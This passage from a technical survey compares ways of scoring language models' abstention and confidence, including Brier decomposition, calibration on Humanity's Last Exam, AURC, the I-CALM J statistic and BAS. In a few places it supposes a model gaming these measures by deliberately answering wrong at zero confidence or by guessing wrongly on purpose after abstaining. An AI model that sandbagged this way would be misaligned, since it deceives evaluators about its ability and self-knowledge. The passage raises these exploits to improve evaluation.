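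Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a way to choose an external threshold that limits the error rate among the answers given. The developer collects graded answers and fixes a list of K candidate thresholds in advance. For each candidate, one counts the n answers it would release and the share of them that are wrong, written r̂, and computes an upper bound on the true error rate:

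$$B = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The developer then uses the candidate that releases the most answers among those with B at or below the target. The true error rate among the released answers is at or below the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose that one of ten candidates releases 500 of Model A's easy answers and 50 of them are wrong. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17. The developer could promise an error rate below 20% but not below 15%, which would take about 1,060 released answers with the same share of errors. An exact binomial bound, which the paper also offers, comes to about 14% with the original 500. (The algorithm as printed leaves out the division of δ by K and takes its candidates from the graded answers themselves, so the proof does not cover it in that form.)

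The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same distribution as the graded ones, which was not the case for TriviaQA and PopQA. Proper scores such as the Brier score have the same limitation. A score measured on a benchmark describes what a filter could achieve on that benchmark, and users who ask other kinds of questions may get much worse results.

### Training against filtering

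A developer can also train a model to abstain. Such a model might use information about its answers that a filter cannot access, but it usually has a single level of coverage, while a filter can operate at any level. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the filter to the trained model's coverage and compares the selective risk of the two.

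They divide the result into two parts. Let r₀ be the share of wrong answers when the original model answers everything, and c the coverage. Then

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

G_ans is the net number of answers that the method corrected, divided by the number of answers it gave. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have answered wrongly.

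When Model A declines the hard half, r₀/c is 0.45/0.5 = 0.90. Its answers have not changed, so G_ans is 0, and G_dis is 0.80. The selective risk is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, as before. If training also corrected two of the five wrong answers on the easy half, G_ans would be 2/50 = 0.04 and the risk would fall to 0.06. The lower risk would make the model look better at abstaining, even though only its answers had improved.

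TruthRL trains models using the net score as the reward, giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined were ones the original models would have got wrong. A filter on the original models reached 84.6% when it judged confidence by whether repeated answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL still had the lower selective risk because it also improved the answers.

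Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a filter afterwards. The filter in the table is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model's answer is right. Each row compares selective risk at one training method's coverage, averaged over the three models and three question sets.

| Training method | Trained to abstain | Original model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
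|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, which teaches from examples of "I don't know" | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The filtered models' advantage over TruthRL is narrow and uneven. They had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL, which differed in their reward for abstaining. Their risk was about 5 points lower on Qwen3-8B but 0.3 points higher on average on the other two models. There is stronger evidence that the filter is more flexible, since changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings.

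These results show that the net score can be a misleading measure of progress in abstention. A model can raise its net score by learning more facts, without getting better at deciding when to answer. Comparing selective risk at equal coverage has the same problem, because more accurate answers also lower selective risk.

### Results at stated thresholds

A user who states a penalty also wants the system to work out how many questions to answer, but matching the coverage leaves out this step. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) included it in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They tested Qwen3-14B at thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85, giving 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

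They trained four versions to abstain by reinforcement learning, at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. For comparison, they filtered the original model's answers with either calibrated P(True) or a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that judged whether each answer was right. They did all training and calibration on TriviaQA and used the NQ-Open questions to test whether the results carried over.

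| | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best version trained to abstain | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter on calibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Filter with trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

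On TriviaQA the selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open every method scored below zero, so a user at the tested thresholds would have done better to ignore the system. The selector's probabilities were still better there than the original model's, with a Brier score of 0.172 against 0.237 after calibration. A good Brier score doesn't rule out a negative result at these thresholds, because the Brier score averages over all thresholds and this test used only two fairly high ones.

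The comparison favors the selector in one respect, because it learned from four answers to each of 2,000 questions, while the versions trained to abstain saw only 504 questions. The grading also accepted only exact matches with listed answers. A reviewer with AI assistance checked 150 responses and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage over the P(True) filter on TriviaQA.

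Terven and colleagues point out a reason why reinforcement learning may struggle to teach the threshold. For each question, the model produces several replies, and the training compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. An answer earns z − t, where z is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If all the replies are answers, t is subtracted from every reward and cancels out in the comparison:

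$$(z_i - t) - (\bar z - t) = z_i - \bar z.$$

Here z̄ is the average of z over the other replies. The threshold affects learning only on questions where the model sometimes answers and sometimes abstains. This may partly explain why the trained versions varied so much between runs, although the paper does not establish this. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2 points, and did so even in a version whose reward always used the same penalty.

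Moon found a related problem after training OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a laxer threshold it had not seen in training. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but a request to keep replies short made it answer 93% of them at 0.75. The external filter scored higher than the model trained on two thresholds at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose threshold utility rose from −0.054 to 0.088 at 0.75, a threshold not used in its training.

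One result favors training more clearly. In *Honesty over accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained some models for a single penalty each and another to follow the penalty stated in the prompt. According to Moon, the single-penalty models beat an external threshold at high penalties, but the other model responded only weakly to the stated penalty. Zhang and colleagues' decomposition is a reason to check how much of the single-penalty models' advantage came from better answers.

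If the result holds up, a developer whose product has one high-stakes use may do better to train the model for that use's penalty for wrong answers than to rely on a filter. Evaluators would then have to test the product's refusals directly, because the abstention would happen inside the model. The result is less encouraging for open rubrics, which require one model to adjust to every penalty.

### From small models to frontier models

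The training experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Moon tested models of up to 32 billion. Some of the failures look smaller in larger models. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. When the prompt gave only the rule, OLMo 2 32B had a threshold utility of 0.33 at a threshold of 0.75, while all 12 smaller checkpoints scored below zero.

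Moon also ran the final versions of the four small models on a revised set of SimpleQA questions to compare them with the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues had tested. Both groups scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. None of the small models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. Kalai and colleagues changed only the number in the wording, so the frontier models must have responded to it to some degree.

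Size does not fully explain the results, however. The commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, abstained at nearly the same rate across penalties from 0.1 to 100. That experiment used harder questions, smaller commercial models and point penalties instead of abstention credits, and any of these could account for the difference. All the commercial models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may follow a stated threshold more closely.

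The results on filters are also hard to apply to frontier models because Zhang and colleagues' best filter reads a model's activations. Developers can do this with their own models, but outside evaluators who use a commercial model through an interface generally cannot. They have to rely on the model's stated confidence or on agreement between repeated answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, stated confidence was too high to keep any of the ten models' scores above zero.

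## Whether either measure separates self-knowledge from capability

Zhang and colleagues found that part of the apparent improvement in trained models' abstention came from better answers. Proper scoring rules can mislead in a similar way. Measuring how well a system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones requires a metric that does not improve merely because the system knows more or the questions are easier. Neither the Brier score nor the usual abstention metrics meet this requirement without adjustment.

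### Three parts of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Put all answers with the same stated confidence into one group. Let group k hold n_k of the n answers, with confidence q_k, and let o_k be the share of them that are right. If a is the accuracy over all the answers, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(q_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

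Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and equals the score of a system that states its overall accuracy every time. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and lowers the score. Reliability is the penalty for misstated confidence, so a high value is bad despite the name.

| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2475 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.125 |
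| Model B | 0.2475 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Model C | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4075 |
| Right 5% of the time, always says 5% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |

The model in the last row does not discriminate between its right and wrong answers, yet its Brier score is much better than Model A's. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence would get the same 0.0475. Uncertainty is highest at an accuracy of 50% and shrinks towards both ends, so very weak and very strong models can get good Brier scores with no discrimination at all. If a model always stated its own accuracy as its confidence, and that accuracy rose from 3% to 25%, its Brier score would worsen from 0.03 to 0.19.

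Subtracting the Brier score from the uncertainty corrects for this. The difference equals resolution minus reliability, which is 0.1225 for Model A, 0 for both Model B and the 5% model, and −0.16 for Model C. A positive result means the stated confidences are more informative to a user than the system's overall accuracy.

The correction does not remove the influence of the questions. On a test of only hard questions, Model A would give 0.2 every time and have a resolution of 0, even though the model had not changed. Two models should therefore be compared on the same test. Even then the comparison may be uneven, because a model has much less to distinguish when every question is hard for it than when half of them are easy.

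### When the system chooses the event

When two weather services forecast the same days, their scores contain the same uncertainty term, which cancels in a comparison. A language model that rates its confidence in its own answers can change that term by changing the answers. In the extreme case, a model that deliberately answers every question wrong and reports zero confidence earns a perfect Brier score.

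A model can also move in that direction without any such strategy. Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between solving a problem and handing it on, then measured how much of their problem-solving ability they kept. When the training examples contained only the right decision, with no reasoning, the six models kept on average 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. One version of Qwen3-8B kept only 49% of its performance in science, but had the best result of the four trained versions on one of the paper's two measures of self-assessment. Reinforcement learning left average performance intact in both subjects.

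Yang and colleagues tested each model's ability again after training and judged its decisions against what it could do then. If training reduces a model's ability, an evaluator who uses only the Brier score might mistake that loss for better self-knowledge.

Reporting accuracy beside the Brier score exposes the loss. The difference between the two, which the case for proper scoring relies on, can also be written with Murphy's terms:

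$$\text{accuracy} - \text{Brier} = a^2 + \text{resolution} - \text{reliability}.$$

Model A scores 0.425, the 5% model scores 0.0025 and the model that is wrong on purpose scores 0, so the exploit no longer works. But the formula adds capability and self-knowledge together. A model with 75% accuracy that always says 75% scores 0.5625, more than Model A, even though it can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. That ranking may be sensible for someone choosing which system to use, but someone studying self-knowledge needs the two terms separately.

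Another remedy is to score fixed propositions. The evaluator writes them in advance and asks every system how likely each one is to be true, so all systems forecast the same events. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, using multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Their models judge each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. One of the confidence measures they test is the agreement among ten such judgments.

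A model can't improve its score through deliberate errors when each statement is either true or false. If it calls an option incorrect with zero confidence, it has in effect assigned that option a 100% chance of being correct. It can get a perfect score only if it can identify the correct options. When one option in four is correct, a system that has no information about the answer can assign 25% to each option and get a Brier score of 0.1875, whatever its other abilities. A calibrated system that assigns 90% to the option it rates most likely and splits the remaining 10% equally among the others gets about 0.047.

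The drawback of fixed propositions is that they test whether a model recognizes an answer, while most users receive answers the model has produced. For an open question, the evaluator also has to supply the candidate answers, and a model might easily reject poor ones but still make confident mistakes in answers it produces itself.

### What calibration error picks up

Calibration error leaves out uncertainty and resolution, so it might seem to avoid the problem. Squaring the gap in each bin before averaging gives the reliability term, and the square root of that term is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Model C's RMS calibration error is 0.40, the same as its expected calibration error, because all its answers fall into one bin.

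Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, so the reliability term cannot exceed the Brier score. The square root of the Brier score is therefore an upper bound on RMS calibration error, a simple case of the bounds in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*. The bound is loose for Model A, where it is 0.35 and the true error is 0.

Estimating calibration error directly requires sorting answers into bins, and chance alone can make accuracy differ from confidence within a bin. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but on 100 questions its measured calibration error would average about 0.04. If its confidences varied slightly around 0.9 and 0.2, and the evaluator sorted the answers into ten bins of ten, the average would be about 0.08. Finer bins can reveal errors that cancel out in coarser ones, but they also add noise to the estimate.

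Müller and colleagues describe a more serious weakness, which is that expected calibration error mostly reflects a model's accuracy when its confidences all fall within a narrow range. They found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option, so their confidence hardly varied between questions. If that confidence happens to match the model's accuracy, the calibration error looks excellent, as it does for Model B. If the model always claims certainty, its calibration error equals the share of answers it gets wrong.

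*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests between which the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell by 88 points but its average confidence fell by only 7. On GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, o1 answered 96.4% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 100%, and its RMS calibration error was 4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it answered 8.0% correctly with an average confidence of 93%, and the error was 83 points.

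### Humanity's Last Exam, early and late

The table shows how accuracy and RMS calibration error on the exam have changed. The early figures come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors. The later ones come from Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, as updated in September 2026. An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale's figures from May, attributes one of those results to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The last column gives the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

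| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second-highest accuracy on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Highest accuracy on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Calibration error fell from 89 for GPT-4o to 39 for the leaderboard's most accurate model. But a model that always claimed certainty would have improved slightly more, from 97 to 45, with the same gain in accuracy. The gain in accuracy is therefore enough to account for the apparent progress in calibration.

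Accuracy can't explain every difference in calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-placed model got almost the same share of questions right, but their RMS calibration errors were 51 and 20. This error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second-placed model's average confidence was at most about 67%. GPT-5 was also much less overconfident than Gemini 2.5 Pro at a similar accuracy.

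Even an error of 20 does not show that a model can tell which of its answers are right. Han and colleagues point out that most models do so poorly on this exam that they can lower their calibration error just by stating lower confidence. They tested this on o3, whose error of 34 was far below o1's 83. Its confidences were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%, so the researchers replaced them with random numbers from the same range. The error rose only to 36, a difference too small to be evidence of good calibration. When they grouped the answers by stated confidence, there was no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. Random confidences would have cut o1's error to 45.

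On GSM8K the order reverses, and o3, the more cautious model, looks worse calibrated than o1. It was right 96.7% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24 points against o1's 4. Its caution also depended on the prompt. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence scores, o3's calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9 points while its accuracy barely changed, even though it did not give the explanations. o3 stated lower confidence on the harder exam than on GSM8K, so its confidence carried some information about the difficulty of a whole test, but little about individual answers within the exam.

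The exam's question selection also inflates calibration error. A question went to review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, if the models did no better than guessing on average. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. Suppose a model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the filter keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, the model has 90% confidence and 0% accuracy on those that remain. The effect is strongest for the models used in the filter, and it extends to later models insofar as they make the same mistakes. A high calibration error on this exam therefore does not imply equal overconfidence on ordinary questions.

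Faulty answer keys have a similar effect, because a model that is confident and right then appears confident and wrong. According to the same encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a July 2025 investigation by FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's makers partially replicated this finding and later launched a continually revised version.

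### Accuracy in the risk-coverage curve

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, needs no bins and is unaffected by overconfidence, but it depends on accuracy. Model B gives every answer the same confidence, so its AURC equals its error rate, which is 0.20 at 80% accuracy. Model A can separate its easy questions from its hard ones, yet its AURC is slightly worse, at 0.207.

One can correct for this by comparing a model with the best and worst rankings that its accuracy would reasonably allow. Let e be the error rate. Random ranking gives an AURC of e. A perfect ranking, which puts every right answer before every wrong one, gives

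$$e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

Model A has an error rate of e = 0.45, so its AURC would be 0.45 with random ranking and 0.121 with perfect ranking. Its actual AURC of 0.207 is about 74% of the way from random to perfect. The model with 80% accuracy has the AURC that random ranking would give it.

Gu and Hopkins (2023) and Traub and colleagues (2024) proposed other replacements for AURC. Traub and colleagues count the wrong answers at each level of coverage as a share of all questions, whereas AURC counts them as a share of the answers given so far. This reduces the weight of a few confident errors at the start of the ranking. In the earlier example of five answers, two of them wrong, placing both errors first gave an AURC of 0.71, but the area under Traub and colleagues' measure is 0.36.

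With many questions, the new area works out as

$$(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

The second term depends on accuracy alone. Model A scores 0.1375, and the model with 80% accuracy scores 0.10, which is better. This repair therefore changes how errors count but doesn't remove the effect of capability. The measure is suited to judging a system's answers and confidence together. AUROC, the part of the measure that concerns ranking, is higher for Model A (0.85 versus 0.5).

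### Forcing a guess after each abstention

All these corrections need a confidence for every answer, so they can't be applied to a system that simply declines to answer. *I-CALM*, from April 2026, tests abstentions directly. The model may first answer or abstain, and after each abstention a second prompt asks for its best guess. The evaluator can then check whether the withheld answers would have been wrong.

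Let S be 1 if the model answered in the first stage and 0 if it abstained, and let C be 1 if its answer or later guess was right. The paper defines

$$\text{ECR} = P(S=0 \mid C=0), \qquad \text{CAR} = P(S=1 \mid C=1),$$
$$J = \text{ECR} + \text{CAR} - 1.$$

The error capture rate (ECR) is the share of would-be errors that the model withheld. Correct answer retention (CAR) is the share of would-be correct answers that it gave. J is 1 if the model withholds exactly its errors and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to whether it would have been right. A model that declines everything or answers everything also scores 0.

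The copy of Model A that declines the hard questions withholds 40 of its 45 errors and gives 45 of its 55 right answers, so J = 0.89 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.71. The copy that answers everything gets 0. The Brier score could not separate these two. Kalai and colleagues' two runs on SimpleQA allow a rough estimate of J for real models, assuming each model would have given the same answers in both runs. J is about 0.46 for GPT-5-mini and 0.03 for o4-mini, although their accuracy was similar when both had to guess.

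*I-CALM* tests a prompting method of the same name. The prompt asks for a confidence with the answer and states that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. It also lists five principles, including telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The table compares the method on PopQA with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain and with a filter on stated confidence set to the same coverage.

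| | Coverage | Selective risk | ECR | CAR | J | Brier score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.35 | |
| GPT-5 mini, filter | 56% | 32% | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 70% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.31 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filter | 71% | 33% | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.381 |
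| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| Llama 3 8B, filter | 45% | 57% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.501 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.423 |

Llama 3 8B's results show how J differs from selective risk. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the model had the lowest selective risk in the table, 12%, because it declined to answer nearly every question. Its J was 0.01, which means its refusals gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. Removing the request for confidence from GPT-5 mini's I-CALM prompt had a similar but milder effect. Selective risk fell from 36% to 26%, but coverage fell from 56% to 25% and J from 0.44 to 0.30, so the model was also withholding many more right answers.

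The paper reports that its method improved J by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative at the same coverage. J rose by 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini but fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini, where the plain filter did better. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, the full prompt had a higher J than versions that left out the principles or the reward for abstaining. On PopQA, the share of wrong answers over both stages changed only modestly, which suggests that the gains there came mostly from choosing better when to answer rather than from better answers.

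J and the Brier score also rank the three models differently. Llama has the highest J under the I-CALM prompt but the worst Brier score. The figures in the table imply that it was right on about 27% of the questions when forced to guess, so if it had stated 27% every time, its Brier score would have been 0.20 instead of 0.42. Gemini would also have done better with a constant confidence, and only GPT-5 mini did better than a constant would have. Readers need J to see that Llama's refusals were well aimed, and the Brier score to see that its stated confidences were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.45.

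A high J also does not mean that a model abstains often enough. Under the announced points, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 70% confident. GPT-5 mini was right on 64% of the questions it answered and averaged about 0.34 points per question over the whole test, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by declining every question.

Capability affects J differently, by setting the threshold for refusing. Withholding an answer that has probability p of being right raises ECR in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − a) and lowers CAR in proportion to p/a, where a is again the overall accuracy. The gain exceeds the loss when p is below a, so a model maximizes J by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds its overall accuracy. For Llama that threshold would be about 27%, while a model with 90% accuracy would have to decline questions it had an 85% chance of answering correctly.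 J therefore measures how well refusals track errors at a threshold that depends on the model's ability rather than a user's choice.

The exploit that affects the Brier score also works on this protocol, because the system makes the second-stage guess itself. Suppose Model B abstains on 50 questions at random and then guesses wrongly on them on purpose. It appears to have withheld 50 of its 72.5 expected errors and none of its right answers, so its J rises from 0 to 0.69. Its accuracy over both stages would fall from 55% to 27.5%, which is a reason to report accuracy beside J, as with the Brier score. A model that puts less effort into its guesses after abstaining would distort J in the same way, but to a lesser degree.

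### Knowing the question is hard

Model A recognizes hard questions, which is one kind of self-knowledge, but it cannot tell which five of its answers to the easy questions are wrong. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that common measures give too much credit for recognizing hard questions. They simulated 100,000 questions, with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ten answers to each. Each answer's chance of being right was 1 minus the question's difficulty.

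| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whether each answer is right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Knows only the question's difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| States 0 or 1 at random, according to difficulty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always states the overall average | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A confidence estimator that does not use the answer still scores well on all three measures if it accurately predicts how hard each question is, even though it gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. AUROC therefore measures the ability to predict difficulty together with the ability to judge a particular answer, although it had seemed to be the part of AURC that capability does not affect.

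A confidence estimate that ignores the answer can still reflect the question's difficulty, which is enough to decide which questions to decline, as Model A does. In the simulation, knowing the difficulty lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.17. Xia and colleagues therefore go too far in calling such an estimate uninformative in practice. However, it cannot help a user choose between two conflicting answers or detect an error on a question that the system usually gets right.

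To test for this, Xia and colleagues propose three measures that use several answers to the same question and do not require the evaluator to know which are correct. Robustness is high if confidence stays the same when the prompt changes only in wording. Stability is high if answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. Sensitivity is high if confidence differs more between the most common and least common answers than among different phrasings of the most common answer. The estimator that uses only the question's difficulty has a perfect stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

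One study applied these measures to ten ways of estimating confidence, using 11 language models and four sets of questions. Most methods were robust and stable but poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings. Part of the success of any filter that relies on these estimates may therefore come from recognizing hard questions.

Because the new measures don't use correctness, a model cannot improve them simply by getting more answers right, but they also cannot show whether confidence moves in the right direction. Sensitivity uses the absolute difference, so a method that gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones can score as well as one that does the opposite. Sensitivity also penalizes some honest reports. A model with no information about a person's birthday should give 3 March and 9 October the same confidence, 1 in 365, and its sensitivity on that question would be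 0.

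## How the choice of error penalty changes the ranking

Anyone who scores an AI system's answers has to decide how much worse an error is than an abstention. An abstention metric uses a single penalty, such as the one point that AA-Omniscience deducts for a wrong answer. A proper scoring rule combines all possible penalties, and its formula determines how much each one counts. Two strictly proper rules can weight the penalties differently and so rank the same two systems in opposite orders, even though both reward honest reports.

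### Weights on the threshold

The rescaled threshold utility is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On this scale, the Brier score weights every threshold equally. Log loss is −ln s for a right answer given at confidence s and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, and it weights threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)). The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) weights it by 1/(1 − t).

| Relative weight at | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 |
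|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BAS | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Log loss | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |

Wu and colleagues, who proposed BAS, describe its weights as uniform, which is true on their scale. They leave the utility unscaled, so a right answer earns every user 1 point and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 99 points for a user with a threshold of 0.99. The rescaled version shrinks that user's gains and losses so that a right answer and a wrong one differ by 1 point. Whether a metric treats all thresholds equally therefore depends on the units chosen for utility.

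With the unscaled utility, a system that answers whenever t is at or below s earns

$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s \quad\text{if right}, \qquad -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s+\ln(1-s) \quad\text{if wrong.}$$

BAS is the average of these values over all questions. A right answer can add at most 1 point, but the loss from a wrong one grows without bound as s approaches 1.

### A model that is too sure of its good answers

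Model D is the same as Model A, except that it reports a confidence of 0.9999 instead of 0.9 on the easy questions, which it gets right 90% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.2475 | 0.4075 | 0.130 |
| BAS (higher is better) | 0.346 | 0.191 | −0.398 | 0.050 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.413 | 0.688 | 1.376 | 0.711 |

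Model D is far ahead of Model B on the Brier score but behind it on BAS and log loss. At thresholds between 0.2 and 0.9, Model D does better because it distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Between 0.9 and 0.9999, it keeps answering easy questions that it should decline, while Model B declines everything and loses nothing. That range is about a tenth of the scale, so it has little effect on the Brier score, but BAS gives it three times as much weight as all thresholds below 0.9 combined.

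Both rankings are valid. Users who deduct fewer than 9 points for an error do at least as well with Model D. Model B is better for users who deduct more, only because it never answers.

BAS and log loss can also rank models differently. If Model D reported 0.999 on the easy questions, its BAS would be 0.165, still below Model B's, but its log loss would be 0.596, better than Model B's. Log loss divides the BAS weight by t, which adds the most weight at low and middle thresholds, where Model D is ahead.

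A wrong answer given at 100% confidence would make BAS minus infinity. Wu and colleagues prevent this by lowering any confidence above 0.9999 to 0.9999, so Model D gets the same score as a model that claims certainty on every easy question. The latter's score depends heavily on the cap. With a cap of 0.99, its BAS would be 0.275 and it would beat Model B. With a cap of 0.999999, its BAS would be −0.18.

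*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a later paper that uses BAS to evaluate AI agents, explains its own large negative values by warning that one wrong result with near-certain confidence can dominate the score. This also makes BAS noisy on small tests. On 100 questions, Model D gets 5 easy ones wrong on average, give or take about 2, and each extra error lowers its BAS by 0.09. Its BAS therefore typically varies by about 0.20 by chance, more than the gap of 0.14 between Models B and D. For the Brier score, the variation is about 0.03 and the gap is 0.12.

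### Twelve models and three tests

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues published BAS results for twelve models. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence for every question. The questions came from SimpleQA, MedQA (medical exams) and AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students). Seven of the models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-3, were more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

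All twelve models scored above zero on MedQA, between 0.39 and 0.76, and below zero on SimpleQA, between −0.48 and −3.86. Declining every question earns 0, so if users' thresholds are spread evenly on the BAS scale, every model did worse on SimpleQA than it would have by always declining. The AIME scores ranged from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI.

Some models with similar results on the usual measures had very different BAS. The clearest case is Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model on SimpleQA.

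| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, SimpleQA | 19.4% | 0.68 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium, SimpleQA | 20.2% | 0.69 | 0.74 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3, AIME | 8.3% | 0.53 | 0.82 | −3.81 |
| Mistral Medium, AIME | 30.0% | 0.55 | 0.50 | −1.42 |

Both models were overconfident, but Llama gave more of its wrong answers at a confidence close to 1. Calibration error is almost the same whether a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.95 or 0.9999, and AURC is identical if the order of the answers stays the same. BAS subtracts 2.0 points for a wrong answer at 0.95 and 8.2 for one at 0.9999. The AIME comparison is harder to interpret, because Mistral's model also solved many more problems and ranked its answers better.

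Llama's BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, with little change in accuracy, when the researchers asked for its three most likely answers with a probability for each and took the most likely one. Recalibration helped more, raising Llama's BAS to 0.024. For this, the researchers used 1,000 graded answers to replace each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. For GPT-oss, 50 to 100 graded answers gave most of the benefit.

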